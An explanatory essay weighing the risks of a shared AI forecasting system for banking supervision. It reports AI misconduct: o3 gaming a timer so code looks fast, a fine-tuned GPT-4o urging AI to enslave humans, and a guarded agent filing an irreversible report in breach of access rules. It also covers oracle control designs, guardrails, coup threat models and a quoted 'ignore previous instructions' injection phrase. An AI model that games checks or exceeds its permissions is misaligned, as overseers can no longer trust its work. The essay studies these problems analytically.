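In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and never warned the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions contained dangerous advice or claims, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

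The researchers chose questions that brought the behaviour out, so the figure is no guide to ordinary conversation. The effect disappeared when they changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, although the code was just as bad. The model had apparently learned from the secrecy as well as from the code. Nobody had told it to be hostile to people, and it only answered questions.

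The other finding, about agents, comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, it was asked to make a program run faster, and it changed the timer so that the program would look fast. On a larger set of other software tasks it cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts, so the behaviour depended heavily on the task. METR also asked the model ten times whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, and it answered no every time.

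A person who cheats knowing that it is wrong has bad intentions, but o3's answers are weaker evidence of such intentions, because a model can correctly answer a question about cheating without having used that knowledge during the task. Samuel could add that people had trained o3 to get high scores, so the cheating was what he called a subsidiary intention, and by his definition he might be right. But a subsidiary intention can defeat the main one, as it did when o3 changed the timer, and the programmer may find out only afterwards.

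### What people still choose

Samuel's statement that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is still true if "put in" covers everything a model might learn from its training, since Betley and colleagues did put in the flawed code. But then it would be true of any machine, whatever the machine did, and would give a supervisor no reason to trust the next answer. Samuel needed the stronger claim that people specify a machine's aims, or at least the rules from which those aims follow. Engineers do write the rules of training, but they cannot tell from those rules how a model will behave.

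People still choose the system's training, connections and permissions. They could refuse to train the central system on the results of its own advice, or decline to connect it to the payment network. If it starts giving strange answers, they could narrow its access while they look for the cause. These choices can protect people from aims that nobody intended, as long as the limits hold against a system that may be good at finding gaps in them. The o3 result is a reason for caution, because METR had not meant the model to be able to change the timer.

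The instrument view therefore depends on a prediction that people will choose sensibly. Burck, Narayanan and Kapoor all offer reasons to expect this, and those reasons are fairly good for a bank's own software, which competitors and a regulator are watching. A supervisor in charge of a shared system faces different pressures. If two banks collapse while officials are still discussing whether to sign a freeze, the next government may well ask why a signature is needed, and it could remove the requirement without anyone deceiving it.

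## The case for a machine built to have no stake in its answers

People choose what the central system's training rewards. If alarming answers score better, training will tend to produce a system that gives them, whether or not anyone would call that a will. According to the third position, people can control even a very capable oracle if it gains nothing from the effects of its answers.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

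*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers the worst case, in which the machine, or oracle, seeks only to maximize its reward and may be of any level of intelligence. The paper also assumes that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, which would earn it more reward than anything else could. Such an oracle will always give that answer. Its operators could protect themselves by switching it off before anyone reads its answer. It would then have no reason to manipulate its readers, but also no reason to tell them anything useful.

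Their counterfactual oracle gets around this with an occasional secret test. Most of the time the oracle answers, receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and people read the answer afterwards. With some small probability, the answer goes to an automatic scoring system instead, and no person ever sees it. The scoring system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The oracle's reward is

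R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity being forecast, such as how much money a bank will hold at the end of the month, and o is the forecast the oracle outputs. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives honest forecasts the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. I<sub>E</sub> equals 1 if the erasure, E, happens and 0 if it doesn't, so multiplying by it makes the reward zero for every answer that people read.

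One common scoring rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². The forecast affects the oracle's score only when it is erased unread, so the best forecast minimizes the expected squared error in those cases. Suppose that if nobody reads the forecast, the bank is equally likely to end the month with €2 billion or €4 billion. A forecast of 3 is always off by 1, so its expected squared error is 1. A forecast of 2 is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its expected squared error is 2. The best forecast is always the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. A forecast that would frighten depositors into leaving cannot improve the oracle's score, because its score is zero whenever depositors hear the forecast.

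When a forecast leads officials to freeze a bank, the designers also leave that freeze out of the score, so that they don't accidentally reward alarming answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea in a simulation with 26 fictional companies, in which a small neural network learned to forecast each company's profit. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If a forecast was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network received feedback only on forecasts that nobody saw. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it kept predicting what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. Companies then earned 30% more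 than their published forecasts.

Forecasts that assume nobody has read them would mislead an investor. The official at the financial supervisor might not mind, because she wants to know which bank will fail if nobody steps in, and these forecasts come close to answering that.

The erasures must be real, though, so in some months the supervisor would get no forecast, and a bank that she could have saved might fail. The scoring system must also be able to work out how good the answer was. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. To ask what a freeze would do to a bank, the supervisor would sometimes have to freeze one without having seen the answer. The scoring system must also be safe from tampering, unlike the timer that o3 changed.

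Sharing the system makes erasures harder still. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, no one can be allowed to ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects someone to do so, it will forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Suppose an erasure hides a forecast about a bank from the supervisor, but three commercial banks ask about that bank the same afternoon and get an answer. Their reaction will affect what happens to the bank they asked about. To keep the test valid, the operator would have to refuse every client's questions about that bank until the outcome was known, and a refusal might itself make people suspicious.

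Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of forty banks. Its reward has to depend on one answer at a time, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several individually harmless answers.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) constructs a counterfactual oracle as one example of a more general method. An AI system using this method models a world that deliberately differs from the real one, works out the best action in that world, and then takes that action in the real one. Holtman also uses the method to design an emergency stop button for agents.

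### Recording who said what

Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a machine that already pursues reward and arrange the rewards so that pursuing them does no harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, hope to train one that never develops preferences. Their design, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor, a system that outputs the probability that a statement is true and is not trained to bring about any outcome. They offer definitions, proofs and informal arguments, but no working system or experiments.

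Bengio and colleagues think today's language models pick up goals in two ways. A model trained to continue text written by people may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that human raters like, and so for the effect its answers have on the reader.

To avoid the imitation, they would never give the predictor a text to continue. A preliminary program would turn each text into a record that somebody said something, with the source, place of publication and date. One of their examples is the Flat Earth Society, whose list of frequently asked questions stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor would take it as true that the society stated this, but would have to estimate from all the evidence how likely the claim itself is. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven statements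 would go into the data as plain facts.

Suppose a bank's chief executive says that deposits are stable. An ordinary language model learns that bankers say this sort of thing when asked about deposits. The predictor gets a record that he said it, and during training it must also estimate the probability that deposits really are stable, as one possible explanation of why he said so. Another explanation is that he wants to prevent a panic. A second component, the Explainer, proposes these explanations, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is.

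Bengio and colleagues expect true explanations to do well in training because a single fact can account for many texts. For example, stable deposits would explain the chief executive's statement, the auditor's letter and the lack of queues outside the branches. A system that had only learned how bankers talk would need a separate explanation for each.

### Approximating a Bayesian posterior

The predictor's answers should come as close as possible to a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner gives to a statement after considering the evidence. The reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible explanation of the world and favours simple ones. It then raises the probability of explanations under which the evidence was likely and lowers the rest.

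Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of banks in a certain position fail, and that chief executives claim deposits are stable at 90% of the sound banks and 80% of the failing ones. Hearing the claim lowers the probability of failure only from 5% to about 4.5%, because chief executives of failing banks make it nearly as often. But if large depositors leave 60% of failing banks and only 2% of sound ones, seeing them leave raises the probability from 5% to about 61%. To weigh a chief executive's claim, the system needs only the rates at which people in his position make such claims when they are true and when they are false.

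Nobody could do this calculation exactly for an entire banking system, so engineers would train a neural network to approximate it. They would measure its error with a number that equals zero only if every answer matches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is trained to match the posterior and its answers do not depend on their consequences. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data, too little computing power or a bad prior.

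### Training that ignores the effects

Most importantly, training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. Engineers finalise the data before training begins, and nothing that happens once people start using the predictor affects that round of training. They may add later events to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

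The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats the release of an answer as an outside intervention and estimates what would follow, much as an economist might estimate the effects of the central bank raising interest rates tomorrow. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if people heard them. Separate code then chooses which to release, using criteria that people can inspect. The predictor may forecast that one answer will cause a bank run and another will not, but its training has given it no incentive to favour either.

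This requirement rules out comparing two versions' forecasts over the past year and keeping the more accurate one, which many customers would consider the obvious way to choose. The more accurate version could easily be the one whose alarming answers had led to more freezes. Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting versions by their errors after deployment because this would reward a system for making the world easier to predict. They would instead choose by performance on the fixed data. It may be hard to persuade a bank to buy a forecasting system selected this way.

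They also state the requirement mathematically. If one swaps possible futures that are equally likely given the past, training should treat the swapped case as it treats the original. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it towards −5 in the same way. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. A bank failure has no obvious mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how much protection the condition gives in realistic cases.

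### A guardrail that can withhold an answer

A predictor with no stake in outcomes also has no stake in avoiding bad ones. This is one side of Yudkowsky's dilemma about oracles. Bengio and colleagues respond by putting the concern for consequences into a separate guardrail, whose rules people write and can inspect.

People first specify a harm, such as a panic among depositors. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of that harm if the answer is released and if no answer is given. It then compares the log-odds of these two probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a threshold amount or more, the system withholds it.

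Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a panic is 2% if the system gives no answer and 6% if it names the bank. Naming the bank raises the odds from about 0.020 to 0.064, which raises the log-odds by about 1.14. If the supervisor has set the threshold for that rise at 0.5, she gets no answer.

That may be the wrong result. The bank could be about to collapse anyway, and a warning might save most of the depositors' money even if it risks a panic. The guardrail counts only the harms that people specified, and Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious choice. They accept that cases where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis, and a bank run is one of those cases.

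Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a similar check on an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and the agent could go ahead only if the estimates fell within preset limits. They want the predictor to be one layer of protection among several, including independent checks, restricted permissions and human approval for some decisions.

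### How likely a dangerous predictor is

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. If the predictor underestimates the harm in just the wrong cases, the guardrail will let dangerous answers through. Training passes through many imperfect versions before it gets anywhere near the posterior, and one of these might make such errors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem is

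probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

Suppose all the networks that random starting values could produce are sorted, before any training, into narrow groups by how far their answers are from the posterior. Some fraction of each group is dangerous, and R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest of these fractions. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. After training, the dangerous fraction of each group, and therefore of all the networks together, is at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

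The numbers in this example are again invented. If at most one random network in 10 million is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous networks up to 50 times more common, the probability of ending up with one is at most 50 in 10 million, or 1 in 200,000. If training could make them 10 million times more common, the bound would be 1, which is useless to the supervisor because no probability can exceed 1.

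The safety argument depends on whether the two factors are small, and nobody can directly calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues think that R<sub>shell</sub> is tiny because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. They imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The predictor would have to misjudge the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

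Without independence, however, the number could be very different. Suppose a predictor has wrongly learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmless. It will probably make the same mistake in every conversation where the chatbot flatters someone that way. If 1% of predictors have learned this, and it is enough to cause the harm, about 1% are dangerous, however many users there are. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their estimate can fail if the dangerous errors match common ways in which networks differ from one another. Errors that share a cause seem quite likely to do so.

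They expect C<sub>bad</sub> to be small because training never rewards predictors for the effects of their answers, so it does not systematically favour dangerous ones. Training could still make dangerous predictors more common by accident, if a feature it favours for other reasons happened to correlate with underestimating harm. The argument is reasonable, but it does not include a numerical estimate of C<sub>bad</sub>.

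Experiments could count against the theory more easily than support it. If researchers searched among predictors of similar accuracy and found many dangerous ones, this would refute the claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence because they might have searched in the wrong places.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem concerns only harm from the predictor's own hidden goals or coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also exclude questions designed to trick the system, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors.

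These are large exclusions for a system that serves banks and intelligence services. Its clients may be rivals, and some will want to connect its answers to their own software. A second country may well build a similar system that forecasts the first one's behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has selected the training data to steer the results, but foreign governments regularly try to plant false reports with intelligence services. Recording such a report only as something a source said should help, because the predictor can then weigh it against other evidence. Likewise, if someone hides the words "ignore previous instructions" in a payment reference, the predictor should treat them as something a person wrote, not as a command. But a government that plants the same story with twenty apparently unrelated sources might still mislead the predictor.

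Another assumption concerns harm that builds up slowly. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but many answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot. For example, none of the ratings that make small regional banks look slightly too risky would come near the threshold on its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to check the total effect separately for each use of the system. They suggest dividing a fixed amount of acceptable risk among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

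Much of the design is also untested. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that turns texts into records must do, but do not provide one. They have not shown that training will favour facts over habits of speech, or that the statement "this bank is solvent" will mean the same thing to the network as it does to people. They propose some tests, such as checking whether the predictor gives the same probability when someone rephrases or translates a statement. Retraining an existing language model on the new kind of data could provide a partial test, but the full design starts from scratch to avoid any drives the existing model has already picked up.

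### Guardrails in practice

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a setup similar to one part of the proposal, in which agents' proposed actions first went through a predictor. The predictors were language models that had not been trained the way Bengio and colleagues propose. The experiments are therefore evidence about guardrails that rely on forecasts, but they provide little evidence about whether a disinterested predictor would be honest.

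Four language models worked as agents on digital office tasks, which had rules about which tools and data the agent could use, and on simulated household chores. Each model worked without predictions, then with a predictor it could consult, and then with a guardrail that checked its proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision. In the main experiment, the same model served as both agent and predictor.

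| Model | Rule-following in office tasks (0–100): no predictions / optional / guardrail | Office task completion (0–100): no predictions / guardrail | Chores completed with confirmed safety: no predictions / guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
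| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

In the office tasks, the guardrail made all four agents follow the rules better, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks, it helped one model a good deal and made the other three slightly or clearly worse. It also took much more computation, because the agents and predictors together processed about six times as much text per office task, and about three times as much per household task, as the agents did without predictions.

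Optional advice did little good. The agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of the office tasks, and after a consultation they changed their next action about nine times out of ten. But the recorded rate at which they corrected unsafe actions never exceeded 20%, and for GPT-5.6-Terra it was zero. In one case, an agent about to file a compliance report consulted the predictor because the filing was irreversible. The predictor found no risk, so the agent filed the report, and the evaluators recorded a breach of the access rules.

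Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models purely as predictors, using records of earlier tasks. The models had to predict whether an action would be risky, looking up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and up to three in the household ones. Some were fairly accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions, and several missed more of them when predicting further ahead. Accuracy can be misleading when risks are rare. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Accuracy would be misleading in the same way for a system that forecasts bank failures.

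Zhao and colleagues then altered the guardrail's messages to test whether the agents used the content of the predictions. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's score for following the rules rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take this as a sign that the improvement in safety need not come from understanding the warnings. However, they kept the predictor's judgment of whether each action was risky, so the guardrail could still block the right actions, and the predictions may have been useful even without meaningful explanations.

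With the judgments reversed as well, Qwen's rule-following score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for following the rules and 4.7 for completing its tasks. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a broken guardrail could look excellent if judged by its safety score alone.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with real results by trying each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's score for following the rules rose from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's hardly changed. All three agents still broke rules, even with better information about the next action. This supports the worry that checking steps one at a time does not make the whole sequence safe.

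The central system's guardrail would have a harder task because it would have to predict how people in many institutions would use an answer over weeks or months, with no copy of the banking system to test it on first. The kind of predictor Bengio and colleagues describe might forecast this better than the models in these experiments, and it would have no stake in the answer that could lead it to understate the risk.

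People would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In one of the household tasks, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug that stood next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow this, so it again proposed pouring the water. The predictor then put the risk at 0.45, although it noted that the strip was still live. This was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail let the agent pour, and the task failed its safety check. The guardrail would have allowed the action even if 0.45 had been an honest estimate, because it compared only that number with the threshold.

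## The case that the danger lies with those who own or consult the machine

An honest predictor answers whoever controls it, and Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse. A minister who asks which depositors fund the opposition might get an accurate answer from a machine that has no goals of its own and switches off whenever he tells it to. According to the fourth position, such a machine is dangerous because it obeys him.

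### The governing machine

The idea is older than the dispute between Wiener and Samuel. On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* printed a review of Wiener's book *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle. Dubarle was a Dominican friar who had trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that the world had almost no computers at the time, and France had none.

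Dubarle expected machines to take over a good deal of office work. His article mentions a machine to run the postal cheque service and, a little further in the future, one to manage a bank. He then imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which would collect information about production and markets, take account of people's average psychology, and work out what was likely to happen and which decision would be best. The article appears in full in *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre.

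He based this on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. With such a machine, the state would be the best-informed player in every field. It could, without violence, leave everyone else to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

Suppose a government wants a bank to lend to a company it favours. It asks the central system when the bank will next run short of cash, and the system correctly predicts Thursday. That morning, an official offers the bank an emergency loan on condition that it finances the company. Although the system has only answered a question about cash, the bank must now accept the government's terms or fail.

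Dubarle doubted that a governing machine would arrive soon, because nobody could yet collect and process enough information and because people react to events in ways that soon make forecasts about them wrong. He saw only two ways to keep the forecasts stable. Either most people don't understand what is going on, and skilled players exploit this and perhaps keep them from finding out, or people willingly leave the decisions to a few privileged leaders. A government that relied on the machine would therefore have a reason to keep its citizens ignorant, even if it had bought the machine with good intentions.

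All this was speculation, and Dubarle soon became more cautious. Triclot quotes a 1950 article in which Dubarle wrote that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was still time to think about it.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) quoted Dubarle and replied that the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He saw the real danger as a person or group using such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that political leaders might manage people with techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He thought something like this already existed on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of machine-like groups of men making policy rather than a single machine.

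Wiener thought people were safe for the time being because machines could not cope with how much human beings vary, and a machine could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had almost disappeared. But a ruler can weaken this protection by reducing those differences. For example, if the central system forecasts poorly because depositors keep their money in hundreds of small banks, the government could close those banks.

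The people who own or consult the machine can be a danger even if Wiener was right to warn in 1960 that people might lose control of fast machines. An official may be unable to follow the machine's reasoning and still use its answers against people who know even less.

### Subordinates who never object

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener described what he called a gadget worshipper, who is impatient with human beings because they are undependable and unpredictable. Such a person chooses meek subordinates and is delighted when a machine can replace some of them. The machine is quick and obeys him without talking back or even giving him a questioning look when his plans are morally doubtful.

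The need for human staff limits a minister's power even without a law. If he asks thirty analysts to find the opposition's donors, one of them may refuse, resign or call a journalist. With the central system, he may need only one person to type in the question, which removes this check.

People are not always an effective check, however. Wiener also wrote that offices, armies and corporations can be machines of flesh and blood, in which people serve as cogs and levers. Thirty analysts who each receive a small part of the task may never realise what they are helping to do.

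Wiener suspected that people also admire machines because they want to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision. They can shift the responsibility onto chance, their superiors or a device they don't fully understand but assume to be objective. He gave the example of a firing squad in which some rifles contain blanks, so that every man can believe he fired a blank. He admitted that this motive is hard to prove in any particular case.

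A freeze recommended by the central system also lets the people involved avoid blame. The official can say that the system identified the bank, the operator can say that the official signed, and the engineers can say that they never chose this bank. All of this may be true, but a depositor who couldn't pay her rent because of the freeze still has nobody to hold responsible.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum concluded that people should not give certain decisions to computers at all. In *Wisdom and Machines*, Angus (1979) recalls Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist's first conversation with a patient. Weizenbaum thought it solved a limited problem, but many people thought it had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language.

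Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. In the Social Science Research Council's summary, deciding is a calculation that could eventually be programmed, while choosing requires judgment, which can take account of non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum thought computers should never make important decisions, even if artificial intelligence turned out to be possible, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

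By this distinction, the system may calculate how much depositors will lose if the supervisor waits until Monday, but a person should choose whether small savers or large ones bear the loss. A recommendation to freeze all transfers above €10,000 already includes that choice, although it looks like the result of a calculation.

Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to give up some kinds of research. Downes, who thinks this part of his argument is weaker, quotes two tests for what they should reject: work that would disgust any civilised person, and work that will obviously have irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. Weizenbaum's example of the second was automatic speech recognition. Phones now use it to take dictation, and it also lets an intelligence service search more recorded calls than its staff could ever listen to. His worry was reasonable, but the second test would rule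 out much useful research, since hardly anyone can foresee all the effects of an invention.

A rule that people must make the important decisions also does little to restrain a minister who needs the system only to find the donors and is happy to make the decisions himself.

### Putting the records in one place

Americans argued about centralised records long before a computer could reason about them. In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale University recommended that the federal government set up a data centre. Researchers had great difficulty combining the punched cards and magnetic tapes that agencies such as the Census Bureau and the tax service kept separately. Edgar Dunn, who reviewed the proposal for the government's budget office, supported it.

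The centre was supposed to produce statistics. Dunn distinguished this from an intelligence system, which collects information about people to learn about them as individuals. But to combine a woman's tax record with her employment record, the centre would have to know that both were hers. The same tapes could then supply either an average income or a file on one person, depending on what somebody asked.

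In July 1966 a US House subcommittee led by Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on computers and privacy. Vance Packard, who had written a popular book about surveillance, was among the witnesses who objected to the proposed national data centre. Paul Baran, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, warned that connecting separate computer systems could create a central data bank even if nobody had planned one. Later that year a government task force under the economist Carl Kaysen defended the proposal and argued that laws and technical safeguards could protect privacy. In 1968 a House committee recommended delaying work on a national data bank until privacy was secure, and the government never built the centre.

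The objectors won, but the agencies kept their records and continued to computerize them. Baran's warning describes the central system better than the original proposal does, because banks and intelligence services could keep all their data on their own premises and still supply it to the system on request.

By 1980 a similar debate had reached France. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the country's school for senior civil servants, wrote in *Le Monde* that the average French person appeared in about two hundred files. In the article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint, he observed that each government office sees only one side of a person, and that connecting the files would put the sides together. He added that a computer can deduce from records things that the people concerned never disclosed or even suspected, and asked whether the law would need to control deduction as well.

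The most important difference between the data centre and the central system is that a clerk at the data centre would have had to know which files to compare, while the central system can work that out itself. If the minister asks who is likely to give money to the opposition next year, the system can identify the relevant payments, addresses and intelligence reports. A law that controls which records an agency may hold does not stop the agency from using the system to deduce something it was never allowed to collect.

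### Taking power with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, develops the argument about subordinates much further. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace many of them. It describes three main dangers. A leader might replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him, somebody might secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that others rely on, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

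These scenarios are hypothetical, and most of them assume AI that can act. A question-answering system cannot guard a building or arrest anyone, so a conspirator who has one still needs people to carry out his plans. But it can help him choose those people. If it has access to payment records and intelligence reports, it might be able to identify which officers are in debt and which are likely to inform on him. Exclusive access is the danger that applies most directly, because the few authorised users of a single shared system have an advantage that nobody else can match.

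The report's remedies include giving several institutions access to the most capable systems and checking models for secret loyalties. For the central system, the first remedy might mean letting parliament's own analysts ask it the same questions the minister can, so that they could at least discover what he is able to find out.

A dispute in early 2026 raised the question of who should decide what such systems are used for. The US Defense Department wanted to use models from Anthropic, an AI company, for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the restrictions in the company's terms on mass surveillance within the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. He supported using the models for lawful foreign intelligence. But he argued that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing,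 and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The department's spokesman had said that the department had no interest in either restricted use and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The day after Amodei's statement, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

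Both sides said they rejected mass surveillance, but they disagreed about who should have the power to rule it out. The department's objection has some force, because voters did not elect Anthropic and cannot remove its managers. But if the law is the only limit, people have no protection from what it already permits, such as the use of purchased records in Amodei's example. A legislature could settle that point with a law that binds both the company and the department.

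### Advice for both sides

Even an operator with good intentions has to decide whom to help when its clients are rivals. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically, with an oracle that advises a defender and an attacker. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. The oracle cannot tell them apart and gives both the same advice.

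An invented example shows how the model works. A thief can try to steal €4 million through one payment channel or €1 million through another, and a bank can inspect only one of them at a time. If the bank inspects the channel the thief uses, it loses nothing. Its best plan is to choose at random, with an 80% chance of inspecting the first channel and a 20% chance of inspecting the second. An attack on the first channel then succeeds 20% of the time, and an attack on the second succeeds 80% of the time, so the thief's expected gain is €0.8 million either way.

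In general, if A is a table of the defender's results, p is the defender's mixture of options and q is the attacker's, the result that the defender can guarantee is

v(A) = max<sub>p</sub> min<sub>q</sub> p<sup>T</sup>Aq

Anyone can work this out on paper for two channels, but with thousands, the hard part is finding which channels are worth using. Mattsson and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the defender's best plan can identify which of the attacker's options are worth using, at least in all but a few exceptional games. Finding the attacker's best plan then only requires solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier to split among many computers. In the example, the thief would use the first channel 20% of the time.

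The main theorem follows from this. Suppose the attacker can solve such equations and any other problem the defender can solve. If the oracle gives everyone the same help, and that help is always enough for the defender to find her best plan, then it is also always enough for the attacker to find his.

The bank would not necessarily be better off without the advice. If it follows its best plan, it loses at most €0.8 million on average, whatever the thief knows. But the advice helps the thief avoid mistakes that the bank could have profited from, and he can use it against banks that never asked for it.

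The oracle can also tell both sides the same thing and help neither. In another of their examples, two people search for a treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places, and they share it if both look in the right one. Without advice, each gets half of it on average. If the oracle tells only one of them where it is, that person's average rises to three quarters, but if it tells both, each still gets half. Two banks bidding for the same failing rival could be in this position, and each would want to be the only one with an answer.

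An operator can restrict who uses the oracle. Mattsson and colleagues mention that AI companies already give only approved organisations early access to some of their most capable models. They also suggest asking users questions that an honest user could answer more easily than an attacker, although an attacker may learn to imitate an honest user if the advice is valuable enough. Both methods require someone to decide who counts as a defender. Two intelligence services that spy on each other will both say they are defending their countries, and useful advice on defence may give one of them the means to attack. Mattsson and colleagues ask whom the oracle should favour after its own advice has reversed the roles of attacker and defender, but they give no answer.

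### Lawful secrecy and what outsiders can inspect

Defenders of a central system can reply that much of this secrecy and control is necessary. A supervisor that publishes the name of a weak bank may cause the run it hopes to prevent, and an investigator who tells a suspect about a search may lose the evidence. Kalfon, who worried about connected files, also admitted that slow paperwork had helped people cheat. He wondered whether the gaps it left were freedoms or only conveniences.

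Mattsson and colleagues give another reason to keep some answers secret. In one of their examples, a defender may be strong or weak, and the oracle can prove publicly that a strong one is strong. Strong defenders benefit from the proof, but everyone then assumes that a defender without one is weak and attacks it. The defender's average result falls from 2 without the oracle to −3.5 with it. If the central system could certify banks as sound, lenders might abandon every bank without a certificate, including those they would otherwise have supported through a difficult month. The operator could prevent this by promising never to issue certificates, if people believed the promise.

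The system's use could be audited while staying secret from the public. The programme that searches Swift's payment data for terrorists already logs every search. A log for the central system could record who asked each question, under what legal authority, which records the system used and who received the answer. Auditors with security clearance could read it without revealing a source, and could check whether the operator had changed the guardrail's threshold shortly before an awkward question.

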